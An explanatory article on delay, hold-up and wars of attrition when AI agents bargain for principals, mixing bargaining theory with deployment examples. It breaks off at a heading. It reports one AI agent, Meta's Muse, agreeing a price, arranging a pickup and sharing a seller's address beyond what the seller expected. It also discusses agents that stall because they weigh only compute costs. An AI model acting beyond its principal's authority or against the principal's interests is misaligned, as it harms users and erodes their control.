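# Strategic delay, hold-up and wars of attrition among AI agents bargaining for principals

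## What is at stake when two AI agents bargain for two principals?

Bargaining is how two parties who would both gain from a deal settle its terms and so divide the gain. People often hire someone else to do it, such as an estate agent or a purchasing manager. Economists call the person or firm being represented the principal. In the 2020s firms began handing the job to software, and most of the newer systems run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An AI agent makes, accepts and rejects offers, while its principal bears the gains and losses. When both sides delegate, the two agents set the price that one principal pays the other.

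Part of what is at stake is who gets more. If the buyer pays $10 too much, the seller gains that $10 and the total is unchanged. But bargaining can also shrink the total that the two sides have to share, and economists had worked out several ways this happens long before language models existed.

### One sale

Suppose a seller can supply a machine part at a cost of $60, and the part is worth $100 to a buyer. Both gain at any price in between. If neither can trade with anyone else, $60 and $100 are their reservation values, the worst price each would accept. The $40 between them is the surplus, the total gain the two sides share if they trade. A price of $80 gives each side $20. A price of $95 gives the seller $35 and the buyer $5, but the surplus is still $40.

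A party's outside option is what it gets if it leaves the negotiation, and a better outside option moves its reservation value. If another customer has offered the seller $70, the seller can make a $10 profit elsewhere and will not take less than $70 here. The surplus from this deal is then only $30.

The price also depends on the protocol, the rules that set who may offer what and when, and how the negotiation ends. If the buyer may make a single final offer, it can offer $61, and the seller should accept because gaining $1 is better than gaining nothing. If the seller makes the single offer instead, the price rises to $99. In most haggling, both sides can make counteroffers, and the price then depends heavily on how much each side loses by waiting. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the fraction of a deal's value left after one more round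 of waiting. With δ = 0.9, a surplus worth $40 in the first round is worth $36 in the second and $32.40 in the third. The loss might come from an idle production line or from goods going out of season. The principal bears this loss, but its agent may act on a different discount factor.

### How the $40 goes missing

Suppose the seller offers $80 immediately and the buyer refuses, hoping to get $75 in the next round. If the seller then agrees to $75, the buyer gains $25 one round late, which is worth $22.50, more than the $20 it turned down. The seller gets $13.50 instead of $20. The refusal makes the buyer $2.50 better off and the seller $6.50 worse off, reducing their combined gain from $40 to $36. The buyer is stalling, which means refusing or postponing a deal that would be acceptable now in order to get better terms later.

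Hold-up causes a loss before bargaining starts, by discouraging investment. Suppose the seller can spend $20 adapting the part to this one buyer's machine, which would raise its value to the buyer from $100 to $130, a net gain of $10. The seller must pay before negotiating, and by then the $20 is sunk and the adaptation is of no use to any other customer. If the two split the surplus evenly, the price is $95, and the seller clears $35 less the $20 already spent, or $15. Without the adaptation it would have made $20. A seller who foresees this does not adapt, so the $10 gain is lost even if the sale itself is quick. If the seller expects the buyer to exploit the sunk cost and push for more than an even split, it has even less reason to invest.

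In a war of attrition both sides pay to wait, and the first to give in loses the prize. Suppose the seller holds out for $90 and the buyer for $70, and every round costs each of them $2 in staff time and fees. The prize is the $20 gap between the two prices. If the buyer gives in after five rounds, the seller has won $30 and spent $10, which leaves it with the same $20 it would have had from splitting the difference at the start. The buyer has nothing left. After ten rounds the two have spent $40, the entire gain from the deal. Delay makes the deal itself lose value over time, but here the part is still worth $100 to the buyer, and the loss comes from what the two sides spend on the contest. Real disputes often involve both kinds of loss.

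### Where agents already negotiate

The largest deployments are in procurement, where big firms buy from thousands of suppliers. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* lists more than 50 companies that use its negotiation software, including Walmart, Honeywell and Linde, with combined spending of $55 billion. A customer's staff set the strategy, limits and approvals, and the agent runs routine supplier talks within those limits. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics centre (CTL), describes Walmart's AI negotiating replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), from the trade outlet PYMNTS, adds that Maersk and Vodafone also run AI negotiators at scale and that the terms are binding. Pactum, which sells the software, puts typical cost reductions at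 1 to 7%, but this figure measures only the buyer's side, so some of the saving may be the supplier's loss.

A later paper, *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025), describes an agent that haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a large Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Thousands of sellers have tried it. One component extracts the buyer's latest offer from the chat, and another chooses among moves such as countering, rejecting or closing. When the agent names a price, it draws one from a range that depends on the buyer's offer and the seller's bottom price, or reservation value.

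Consumer assistants moved the same way during 2026. In March, Meta (2026) offered Facebook Marketplace sellers automatic replies that answer buyers' questions from the listing. By September it was launching a personal agent called Muse. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can "negotiate on [users'] behalf", for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill. It keeps working after the user closes the app. Delegated purchasing need not involve haggling, though. Shao (2026) reports in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that companies can now give an agent a budget and rules for choosing software.

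In most of these cases the other party is a person. Pactum advertises how many suppliers prefer its agent to a human negotiator, and FishBargain talks to human buyers. *When Agents Meet*, written by Venkit, Wu and colleagues for the software company Salesforce in December 2026, still sets its example of a buyer's assistant dealing with three car dealerships' sales agents in the "near future". Anthropic's Project Deal, in which employees' agents traded real belongings with one another, is an exception, but most of what researchers know about agents bargaining with agents comes from experiments.

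### Cheaper rounds and slower deals

The economists' argument for delegating is that it lowers transaction costs, the costs of using a market, such as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, starts from Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that these costs shape how firms and markets organise themselves. Much of the cost is human labour, and an agent can do a good deal of that work for the price of computing. In the $60/$100 sale, an even split brings each side only $20, so neither will bother if haggling takes $25 worth of their time, but the sale goes ahead if agents can haggle for a few cents.

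There is some evidence that this happens. Pactum's *How Honeywell is Running Autonomous Procurement at Enterprise Scale* reports that Honeywell had hundreds of supplier contracts its staff had no time to negotiate, and that Pactum's software has since concluded more than 2,500 negotiations there. The count comes from the vendor, but the mechanism is the one Shahidi and colleagues describe, in which low costs make it worth attempting things nobody would otherwise have tried.

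The same low costs remove one of the main reasons people stop haggling. Classic bargaining models assume that people want to finish because their time and attention are scarce. Shahidi and colleagues point out that computing power is what limits an agent. An agent can start earlier, hold many negotiations at once and keep each one going longer, even if the principal would rather be done. Their example is an agent that begins negotiating rentals for summer 2027 in January 2026.

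Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and has an offer of $80, but the buyer's agent expects one more round to lower the price to $78. If the buyer's discount factor δ is 0.9 per round, the buyer should take the $80, because a gain of $22 one round later is worth only $19.80 now, less than the $20 gain from accepting. An agent that counts only its own running costs will ask again. The user's bill is unlikely to stop it either. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports a free tier and flat monthly plans at $20 and $100, so another message to the seller presumably adds little or nothing to what the user pays.

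However, more rounds do not have to take more time. An older Fox Business report, *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, said that Walmart's negotiating chatbot closed deals in days rather than weeks, and Pactum said at the time that its software had handled 2,000 of the retailer's suppliers simultaneously. Kong and colleagues attribute many lost sales on Xianyu to sellers being offline when a buyer writes, a delay that an agent eliminates. In their tests, the full system also closed more deals than a plainer version (69% against 55%) in slightly fewer turns, though they did not compare it with human sellers. Exchanging ten offers in a minute is almost no burden to two principals. Rounds become a burden when they include something slow, such as a manager's approval or an agent that holds back its reply because waiting might bring better terms.

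When persistence takes little effort, it can also harm third parties. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, which AI has made so easy that employers may face a flood of candidates and find it harder to pick the right one. In bargaining, a buyer's agent could similarly keep ten sellers talking with little effort, while nine of them wait for a sale they will not get.

### Stalling, search and error

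Two agents may negotiate for a long time because they are looking for better terms or because one of them has made a mistake, so a long negotiation doesn't prove that anyone is stalling.

When two agents bargain only over price, they have little to discover that would benefit both principals, since every price between $60 and $100 divides the same $40 surplus. They may have more to discover if they also negotiate the delivery date. Suppose the seller would save $8 by delivering on Friday and the buyer does not mind. The surplus is then $48. If the agents need a second round to find this out, a 10% discount for the delay reduces it to $43.20, which is still more than the $40 available at once, so both principals can be better off.

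In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over a quantity and a payment in 9,840 negotiations. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the goods was. Agreement took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the game's equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone. The strongest models took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75) but captured more of the possible surplus (98.9% against 91.0%, before any deduction for the time taken). Liang and Xu interpret the delay as search, with capable agents using proposals and rejections to find better contracts. Their interpretation is sensible, because an agent that only wants a bigger share has no reason to enlarge the total. But stalling remains possible, since an agent can look for a better contract and hold out for more of it in the same message.

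In the same experiment, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. An agent that can misjudge its payoff badly enough to accept a loss can presumably also refuse a good offer, and that refusal would look like toughness to the other side.

Mistakes about an agent's authority can be just as misleading, because the other party may find them hard to tell from deliberate delay. In late September 2026 a buyer came to a Toronto apartment building to collect a keyboard from Matt Robb, who was out and knew nothing about the visit. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a standing message setting had let Muse reply for Robb, who expected another request for approval first. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address* (Kanchwala,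 2026) reports that, by Robb's account, the agent had also agreed to a price and given out the address. The buyer waited for about 20 minutes and left with nothing.

Whether a refusal is stalling depends on its purpose, which is seldom clear from a transcript alone. An experimenter can learn more by changing one thing at a time. The experimenter first fixes every term except the price, so that the agent has nothing left to search for but a better price for its own side, and then tells the agent credibly that no better offer will come. An agent that was stalling should now accept, while one that has miscalculated may keep refusing.

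Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, applied this kind of design to hold-up. After the main games, they put agents in situations that ordinary play had never reached, reworded the instructions, and changed the numbers so that a rule of thumb and a profit calculation gave opposite answers. Of the 185 sellers given the changed numbers, 184 followed the profit calculation. In the original games the rule and the calculation gave the same answer, so those games could not have shown this. The team also ran some games without asking for written reasons, to check whether asking for them changed how the agents played.

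Less of this is possible in deployed systems, because the other side's reservation value is hidden. But a principal knows its own reservation value and can search its agent's log for rejected offers that were better than it.

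## Why would rational bargainers delay a deal both want?

A bargainer gains from stalling only if the other side will then make a better offer. Economists first studied stalling between two bargainers who know everything about each other, and found that neither gains by waiting. Both can see where the haggling would lead, so they agree in the first round. Delay must therefore have some other cause, and the one economists have studied most is private information.

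### Alternating offers

Most later work starts from the game in Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), in which two players divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes a split. Player 2 either accepts, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes its own proposal in the next round. They alternate proposals with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of waiting multiplies player 1's payoff by δ1 and player 2's by δ2, and both players know both numbers.

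Empty threats don't affect the solution. Player 2 may threaten to refuse anything below 90% of the pie, but player 1 can disregard this if player 2 would do better by accepting less.

Because there is no last round, the game looks the same every time player 1 proposes. Let x be the share player 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share player 2 keeps when it proposes. If player 2 rejects an offer, it gets y one round later, which is worth δ2y now. It therefore accepts δ2y, and player 1 has no reason to offer more:

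x = 1 − δ2y

The same reasoning applies when player 2 proposes:

y = 1 − δ1x

Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − δ2 + δ1δ2x, and so

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 keeps 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and player 2 gets about 0.47. Player 2 accepts at once because rejecting would get it 0.53 one round later, which is also worth about 0.47 today.

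This derivation assumes that player 1 expects the same share each time it proposes, but the outcome is unique even without that assumption. Let m be the smallest share player 1 could get as proposer in any equilibrium, and M the largest share player 2 could get as proposer. Player 2 always accepts an offer above δ2M, so m is at least 1 − δ2M. Player 1 never accepts less than δ1m, so M is at most 1 − δ1m. Together, these bounds imply that m is at least (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2), and a matching argument shows that player 1 can never get more than that.

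Under Rubinstein's rules, the seller in the earlier $60/$100 sale would ask for $81.05 if it proposed first. The buyer refused $80, hoping to get $75 in the next round. That refusal is a mistake. The seller would reject $75, a gain of $15, because its own next proposal is worth $18.95 to it after the delay. The lowest price it would accept is $78.95. At that price the buyer would gain $21.05 a round late, which is worth $18.95 now, less than the $20 it refused.

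Patience still affects how the players split the pie. If player 2's discount factor falls to 0.8 while player 1's stays at 0.9, player 1's share rises from 0.53 to 0.71. But player 2's impatience is common knowledge, so player 1 does not have to prove anything by waiting. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each player a fixed sum. Player 1 gets the whole pie if player 1's cost is lower. Taken literally, this result would favour an agent that pays a cent per round over a person whose time is worth more.

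### A buyer with a private value

Now suppose the seller does not know the most the buyer would pay. The seller's cost is 0, and the buyer's value v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller names a price, and if the buyer refuses, the seller names one more. Both discount second-round payoffs by a factor of δ = 0.9.

A buyer who expects a lower second price has a reason to refuse the first, but waiting costs more when v is high, because there is more gain to postpone. So there is some cutoff c above which buyers accept the first price. If the buyer refuses, the seller infers that v lies between 0 and c, and its best second price is c/2. A buyer whose value is exactly c must be indifferent between buying now at p1 and waiting:

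c − p1 = δ(c − c/2), so p1 = c(1 − δ/2) = 0.55c

The seller sells at p1 with probability 1 − c, and one round later at c/2 with probability c/2. Its expected profit is 0.55c(1 − c) + 0.9c²/4, which is highest when c = 0.55/0.65, or about 0.846. The first price is then about 0.465 and the second about 0.423.

A buyer with v = 0.9 gains 0.435 by accepting the first price of 0.465 and 0.429 by waiting, so it accepts. A buyer with v = 0.7 gains 0.235 by accepting and 0.249 by waiting, so it rationally stalls, even though the price is well below its value. The seller cannot prevent this, because a buyer with v = 0.3, for whom 0.465 is too high in any case, gives the same reply.

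Buyers who value the good above 0.846 buy at once, those between 0.423 and 0.846 wait for the second round, and the rest never buy. Undiscounted efficiency, the share of the possible surplus that deals realise whenever they happen, is 82%. Discounted efficiency, which also subtracts the value lost to waiting, is 77%. In this example, then, missed sales lose more surplus than delay does. The seller would prefer to rule out the second round. If it could commit to a single price of 0.5, its expected profit would rise from 0.233 to 0.25, but discounted efficiency would fall to 75%.

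Economists call this pattern screening, because falling prices sort buyers by how much they value the good. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) reviews models with many more rounds, where the same indifference condition links each price to the next. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some loss is unavoidable when both sides have private values and cannot be sure a deal is worthwhile.

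### What happens when offers come faster

Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose its monopoly power if it could change its price often enough. Customers would expect the price to fall soon and would refuse to pay much more than that lower price. The argument also applies to bargaining with one buyer, because the buyer's possible values correspond to Coase's many customers. Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson proved a version in 1986 for the "gap case", where the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's cost. As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the opening price falls to that lowest value and the delay disappears.

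Suppose the seller's cost is zero and the buyer's value is $100 with probability 80% and $50 otherwise. Waiting a day costs each side 10% of its gain. With one offer a day, the formulas in the review by Ausubel and colleagues give prices of $59.50, $55 and $50. A $100 buyer is indifferent between the three and accepts the first with probability 75%. After one refusal the seller therefore puts the chance of a $100 buyer at only 50%. After two refusals it is sure the value is $50 and asks for exactly that. Faster offers do not add rounds in this example, so they shrink the whole process:

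| Time between offers | δ per round | Prices asked | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.9 | $59.50, $55.00, $50.00 | 2 days |
| One hour | 0.9956 | $50.44, $50.22, $50.00 | 2 hours |
| One second | 0.999999 | $50.00 each time, to the nearest cent | 2 seconds |

The seller loses most of its bargaining power as offers become more frequent. If it could commit to a price of $100 forever, it would earn $80 on average. It earns $53.70 with daily offers and barely more than $50 with offers every second.

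For agents that exchange offers in seconds, this theory predicts quick deals on terms that favour the side with the private information. A seller therefore has a reason to limit how often its agent may cut the price. According to Ausubel and colleagues, the model can explain a long delay in real time in this gap case only if something limits how often the parties can make offers, or if one side is much more impatient than the other.

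The buyer's replies may not help the seller much either. In a related model where both sides make offers, Ausubel and colleagues describe equilibria in which the buyer never makes a serious counteroffer, because doing so would reveal that the buyer places a high value on the good. In their example with a uniform distribution, this holds at an interest rate of 10% a year whenever offers are less than 21 months apart. A buyer's agent that keeps making absurdly low counteroffers could therefore be following a sensible strategy.

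### Where speed does not settle it

Without a gap, the Coase conjecture is only one possible outcome. In the earlier example, the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the seller's cost is 0. If the seller can now make as many offers as it likes and the buyer's decisions depend only on the current price, the opening price at 10% annual interest is 4.2% of the highest possible value with weekly offers and 1.63% with daily ones. The same formula gives about 0.006% with an offer every second.

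But Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, proved that as offers become more frequent, any seller profit between zero and the full monopoly level can occur in equilibrium. To get close to the monopoly profit, the seller starts its price near 0.5 and lowers it very slowly. If it ever cuts faster, the buyer concludes that the price is about to collapse and refuses to pay more than a trivial amount. To avoid this, the seller keeps cutting slowly, and buyers with low values wait a very long time. This equilibrium fails in the gap case because the seller must eventually reach a last round in which it sells to everyone left, and both sides can reason backward from there. Without a gap, there is always some chance that a buyer with a still lower value remains, so no last round exists.

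Speed can even prevent trade when the seller's cost is also private. Ausubel and Deneckere showed in *Durable Goods Monopoly with Incomplete Information* that if the lowest-cost seller opens near its own cost, as Coase's logic implies, the probability of trade falls towards zero. A low-cost seller earning almost nothing would gain by posing as a high-cost one, and high-cost sellers can deter this only by waiting so long to trade that posing is no longer worthwhile. Ausubel and Deneckere also found other equilibria with much more trade, so how often fast agents trade could depend heavily on what each expects of the other.

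Two papers from autumn 2026 show that the outcome also depends heavily on what is being sold. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (Whitmeyer, 2026) studies a seller with many goods, each with an independent high or low value to the buyer. The total value of a large bundle is fairly predictable, so the seller can ask for nearly all of it and expect the buyer to accept. The seller's revenue approaches the buyer's full expected value if the number of goods grows fast enough relative to the parties' patience. If offers become frequent enough relative to the number of goods, Coase's result holds again.

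Li (2026), in *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment*, finds that a data broker who can offer a menu of datasets and prices closes the deal immediately. A broker limited to one package at a time may get anything from a low payoff to nearly the best it could achieve with full commitment, even in the "gap" case, where gains from trade are certain.

### Delay as a signal

In the screening models, the seller sets the pace, and the buyer can only accept or wait for the next price. In a 1987 model by Anat Admati and Motty Perry, a party that rejects an offer also chooses how long to break off contact. A buyer can then show that its value is low by staying silent for a long time, because a buyer with a high value would lose too much by waiting that long.

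Suppose the same buyer, who values the good at $100 or $50, faces a seller, and each day of waiting reduces both sides' gains by 2%. If the seller knew the buyer's value and they could exchange offers very quickly, they would split that value evenly, at a price of $50 or $25. If the seller doesn't know the value but thinks $100 is likely enough, it opens at $50. A $100 buyer accepts and gains $50. A $50 buyer rejects, goes silent and returns with an offer of $25. A $100 buyer who copied this would gain $75, but only after the delay, so the silence must last long enough to reduce the worth of that $75 to $50. That takes about 20 days, by which time the $50 buyer has lost a third of its gain.

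Faster communication does not shorten this wait, because the wait signals a low value only if a $100 buyer would lose too much by waiting as long. The two sides must also be unable to reopen talks early. Once the buyer has chosen a long silence, the seller knows the value is $50, and both would gain by settling at $25 immediately. But if they could do so, a $100 buyer could choose the same silence and get the low price without the long wait. An agent that always answers messages may therefore be unable to signal in this way unless its principal can cut off its contact.

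Peter Cramton extended the model in 1992 to cases where neither side knows the other's value. Both sides wait at first. The side with more to gain from a deal tends to make the first serious offer, which reveals that side's value. The other then accepts or waits longer to show that its own position is strong.

Delay can signal how much a party values a deal only if the party's loss from waiting depends on that value. In a 1986 model by Perry, every round costs a fixed sum regardless of the party's value, and Ausubel and colleagues point out that delay then cannot signal value. By the same logic, the other side can learn about what a principal would pay from what the principal loses while its agent holds out, but not from the agent's computing bill.

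### Strikes and eBay

Strikes were for a long time the main evidence on costly delay. According to John Kennan and Robert Wilson's 1989 survey, which Ausubel and colleagues summarise, strikes occur in 10 to 20% of contract negotiations. If a strike is how a firm shows that it cannot pay more, longer strikes should end in lower wages. One American study found wages 3% lower per 100 days of strike, but another study found no significant relationship. American data gave more support to the prediction that strikes are more common and longer when the union is more uncertain about the firm's position. Strike frequency and length both rose with the volatility of firms' share prices, a rough measure of that uncertainty.

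Both the screening and signalling models need adjustment to fit the strike data. Strikes in the United States lasted about 40 days on average, which may be too long for the screening model to explain if the union can make a new demand every day. Oliver Hart proposed that strikes last longer when they cost little at first and become expensive later, for example once inventories run out. The standard signalling model predicts disputes in more than half of negotiations, which is too many. Adding a fixed cost of starting a strike lowers the predicted share.

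eBay's Best Offer system gives a much closer view, because its rules resemble Rubinstein's. Buyer and seller alternate, and in the years studied each could make up to three offers, with 48 hours to answer each one. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, examined more than 25 million of these negotiations. Sellers accepted the buyer's first offer 33% of the time, and 45% of negotiations ended in a deal. Buyers who later chose slower shipping, which the researchers took as a sign of patience, tended to get lower prices. The published version, *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020), also reports habits that existing theories do not explain. People matched each other's concessions, and they liked to make and accept offers halfway between the last two.

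These counts cannot separate the effect of delay from the traits of people who delay. *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* (Fong and Waisman, 2025) tries to isolate the effect by using how long the same person took in an earlier, unrelated negotiation. The median counteroffer took about an hour and a half, and the average five to seven hours. Doubling the seller's delay reduced the chance of a sale by 4.4%, or 1.3 percentage points, and raised the final price relative to the buyer's first offer by only $0.74. Doubling the buyer's delay made the seller 5% more likely to accept and 4.4% less likely to counter.

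Fong and Waisman consider this consistent with Cramton's model, since each side seems to treat a slow reply as a sign of a strong position. But they cannot tell whether people delay on purpose, and they cite a 2001 laboratory experiment that rejected the signalling explanation. A person may reply slowly just because they were asleep or at work, reasons that don't apply to an AI agent.

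## What is a war of attrition, and how much does it waste?

In a war of attrition, each side can only hold out or accept the other's terms, and each waits in the hope that the other will give in first. This can happen even when both sides know each other's values and costs exactly. Rubinstein's bargainers had the same information, but they agreed at once because they could propose any split. In the screening and signalling models, bargainers delay because one side does not know what the deal is worth to the other.

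Maynard Smith devised the game in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) to explain animal displays, contests in which the animals make no physical contact and the one that continues longer wins. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2022) lists later applications, including strikes, firms leaving a declining industry and competition between technical standards.

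### Why the contest uses up the prize

Let V be the value of the prize and c what each side loses per minute of waiting. Each side chooses when it will quit if the other has not. The first to quit gets nothing, and the other gets V. Both lose c for each minute until that point, so a winner that was prepared to wait much longer loses nothing for the time it did not have to wait.

Suppose V is $100, c is $1 a minute, and every bargainer in a population waits exactly 30 minutes. Any two of them tie, and if a coin toss decides the winner, each expects $50 minus $30, or $20. But someone who waits slightly longer wins every time and gains about $70. Waiting slightly longer also beats any other fixed waiting time. If the fixed time is very long, quitting immediately is also better than tying. For example, if everyone waits 80 minutes, each expects to lose $30.

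In a symmetric equilibrium, then, both sides must quit at random. Let λ be the concession rate, the chance per minute that a side gives in, given that it has not done so yet. Waiting for one more short moment dt costs c·dt and wins V with probability λ·dt. A side is willing to randomise only if the two balance:

λV = c, so λ = c/V

When both sides concede at this rate, the contest ends at a rate of 2c/V and lasts V/(2c) on average. Each side incurs a cost of c per unit of time, so the total expected cost is 2c × V/(2c) = V. On average, the contest uses up the whole value of the prize, and neither side expects a net gain. Maynard Smith showed that this behaviour is nevertheless evolutionarily stable, because rare individuals who chose when to quit differently would not spread.

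With V = $100 and c = $1, each side concedes at a rate of 1% a minute and the average contest lasts 50 minutes. About 37% of contests last longer than that, and in those the two sides together spend more than the prize is worth. In 13.5% of contests, each side spends more than $100. A side that has already spent this much has no new reason to quit, because it can't get the money back and the next minute still costs $1 for a 1% chance of winning $100.

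The prize in a war of attrition is only the difference between winning and losing. Maynard Smith makes this point about animals fighting over food, which would starve if every contest used up all the energy in the meal. The winner's advantage over the loser is the energy the loser must spend finding another meal. In the $60/$100 sale, where the seller held out for $90 and the buyer for $70, the prize is the $20 gap. If each round costs each side $2, each gives in at a rate of 10% a round and the contest lasts five rounds on average. The expected waste is $20, half of the $40 surplus. Each side expects to end up with $10, the same as if it had accepted the other's price at the start.

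### What changes when waiting is nearly free

If the cost of waiting falls from $1 to $0.01 a minute, as it might when a firm replaces a negotiator with software, the equilibrium concession rate falls to 0.01% a minute and the average contest grows from 50 minutes to 5,000, about three and a half days. The expected waste is still $100, because each minute costs a hundredth as much but the two sides wait a hundred times as long.

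This result assumes the contest can go on indefinitely. If the talks had to end after an hour, the two sides together could spend at most $1.20 on waiting, although they might lose the whole deal if it lapsed at the deadline.

The calculation also assumes that c includes all the principal's costs of waiting. Suppose each principal loses $1 a minute from an idle production line, but both agents count only the $0.01 a minute they spend on computing. Because computing is so cheap, they will still wait 5,000 minutes on average, which costs each principal about $5,000 in a contest over $100. The waste stays at $100 only if the agents act on their principals' real costs.

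People do not fight quite as hard as the theory predicts. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2007), in *Less fighting than expected*, found that laboratory subjects systematically underbid in wars of attrition, though they overbid in a related auction where everyone pays their own bid. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture (2024), union contract talks end in compromise more often than war-of-attrition models predict, and one side rarely concedes completely. The game does not allow compromise, but when two agents are stuck at $70 and $90, either can usually propose $80, unless doing so would reveal that it is willing to concede more.

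### Equilibria in which one side quits at once

The same game also has equilibria with no waste. If the buyer is sure that the seller will hold out for more than 100 minutes, the buyer's best response is to quit immediately, so the seller never has to wait. The reverse, in which the seller quits immediately, is also an equilibrium.

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, showed that there can also be a continuum of equilibria in between. In these, one side quits at the start with some probability q, and if it does not, both concede gradually as before. The expected waste in the $100 game is (1 − q) × $100, and since the payoffs alone do not determine q, it can be anything from nothing to the whole prize.

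A convention could let both sides avoid the contest. Maynard Smith considered contests in which both sides can see some difference between them, such as which one arrived first. The rule "the later arrival gives way" is stable even if arriving first brings no advantage in a long fight, and so is the opposite rule. Either rule settles the contest as well as a coin toss would. Two bargaining agents could also avoid the contest if both followed a rule such as "the buyer's agent yields". The buyer would be no worse off than in the symmetric equilibrium, where its expected net gain is also zero.

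Announcing an intention to hold out does not help. Maynard Smith observed that if announcements need not be true, everyone will announce that they will go on forever. Behaviour during the contest may also reveal little. He cites a study of Siamese fighting fish that found no consistent difference between the behaviour of eventual winners and losers until close to the end. A negotiating agent's messages could likewise look equally firm whether or not it is about to give in.

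### When each side's value is private

Now suppose that each side knows only its own value for the prize, v, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that waiting reduces a side's payoff by 1 per unit of time. In the symmetric equilibrium, a side with value v quits at a definite time T(v), and sides with higher values wait longer. Neither side needs to randomise, because its rival doesn't know its value and so can't predict when it will quit.

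A side with value v that has waited until T(v) knows that its rival's value is at least v. Outlasting rivals with values up to v + dv would cost it T′(v)·dv in extra waiting and win v with probability dv/(1 − v). It is indifferent when these are equal:

T′(v) = v/(1 − v), so T(v) = −v − ln(1 − v)

In the solution given by Nalebuff and Riley (1985) in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, if values run from $0 to $100 and each minute costs $1, a side that values the prize at $20 quits after about 2 minutes, one that values it at $50 after 19 minutes, and one that values it at $90 after 140.

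A result from auction theory makes the waste easier to calculate. Klemperer (2000), in *Why Every Economist Should Learn Some Auction Theory*, explains that the two sides' combined spending must on average equal the revenue from an ordinary ascending auction for the same prize. This holds because both methods give the prize to the side that values it most, and a side with the lowest possible value gains nothing from either. The winner of an ascending auction pays the second-highest value, which averages 1/3 when the two sides' values are uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's value averages 2/3, so a war of attrition wastes half of the prize's average value to the winner.

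That is better than wasting everything, but a coin toss would do better. It would give the prize to a side with an average value of 1/2 and waste nothing. The contest gives it to a side with an average value of 2/3 but wastes 1/3, which leaves only 1/3. The waste is larger than the gain from finding out who values the prize more. As before, a lower cost per minute only makes the contest longer.

The other equilibria remain even when values are private. Nalebuff and Riley found a continuum of them, in which one side is more aggressive throughout. In one, a seller who values the prize at $50 quits at the same moment as a buyer who values it at $10. They also found that only one equilibrium remains if each side has some chance of never giving in. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2026) uses such players to get an essentially unique equilibrium in a contest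 over who will pay for a public good, with any number of players.

### Opponents who may never give in

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) bases a theory of bargaining on stubborn players. Two parties divide a surplus of size 1. With probability z₁, party 1 is a stubborn type that always demands the share α₁ and never accepts less. Otherwise it is rational and can pretend to be stubborn. Party 2 has the corresponding values z₂ and α₂, and the two demands add up to more than 1. Waiting carries no fee, but each party discounts future gains at its own interest rate, r₁ or r₂.

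A rational party that proposes a compromise reveals that it is flexible, while its opponent might still be stubborn. Abreu and Gul show that when offers are frequent, the flexible party then accepts its opponent's demand almost immediately, for reasons similar to those behind the Coase conjecture. So when both parties might be stubborn, each prefers to let the other reveal itself first, and the result is a war of attrition.

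The outcome does not depend on the details of the protocol, as long as both parties can make offers often. Unlike in the gap case of the Coase conjecture, faster offers do not eliminate delay here, so two agents that exchange messages every second could still hold out for hours.

To find party 1's concession rate λ₁, consider party 2's choice. If party 2 concedes, it gets 1 − α₁. Waiting for a short time dt costs it interest of r₂(1 − α₁)·dt. If party 1 concedes in that time, party 2 gets α₂ instead, a gain of α₁ + α₂ − 1. Party 2 is indifferent when

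λ₁ = r₂(1 − α₁)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1)

and the formula for party 2 is the same with the numbers swapped. If both demand 60% and the interest rate is 10% an hour, each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 an hour. With equal reputations, a rational party expects 40%, the same as if it conceded at the start. A stubborn party expects less, because it can never accept 40% when the other side holds out. Together they therefore lose more than 20% of the surplus. The loss grows quickly with the size of the demands:

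| Each party's demand | Concession rate per hour | Rational party expects | Surplus lost (more than) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.45 | 45% | 10% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 0.03 | 20% | 60% |

Cutting the interest rate to 1% an hour would make every contest ten times as long and leave these losses unchanged.

### Who gives in at the start

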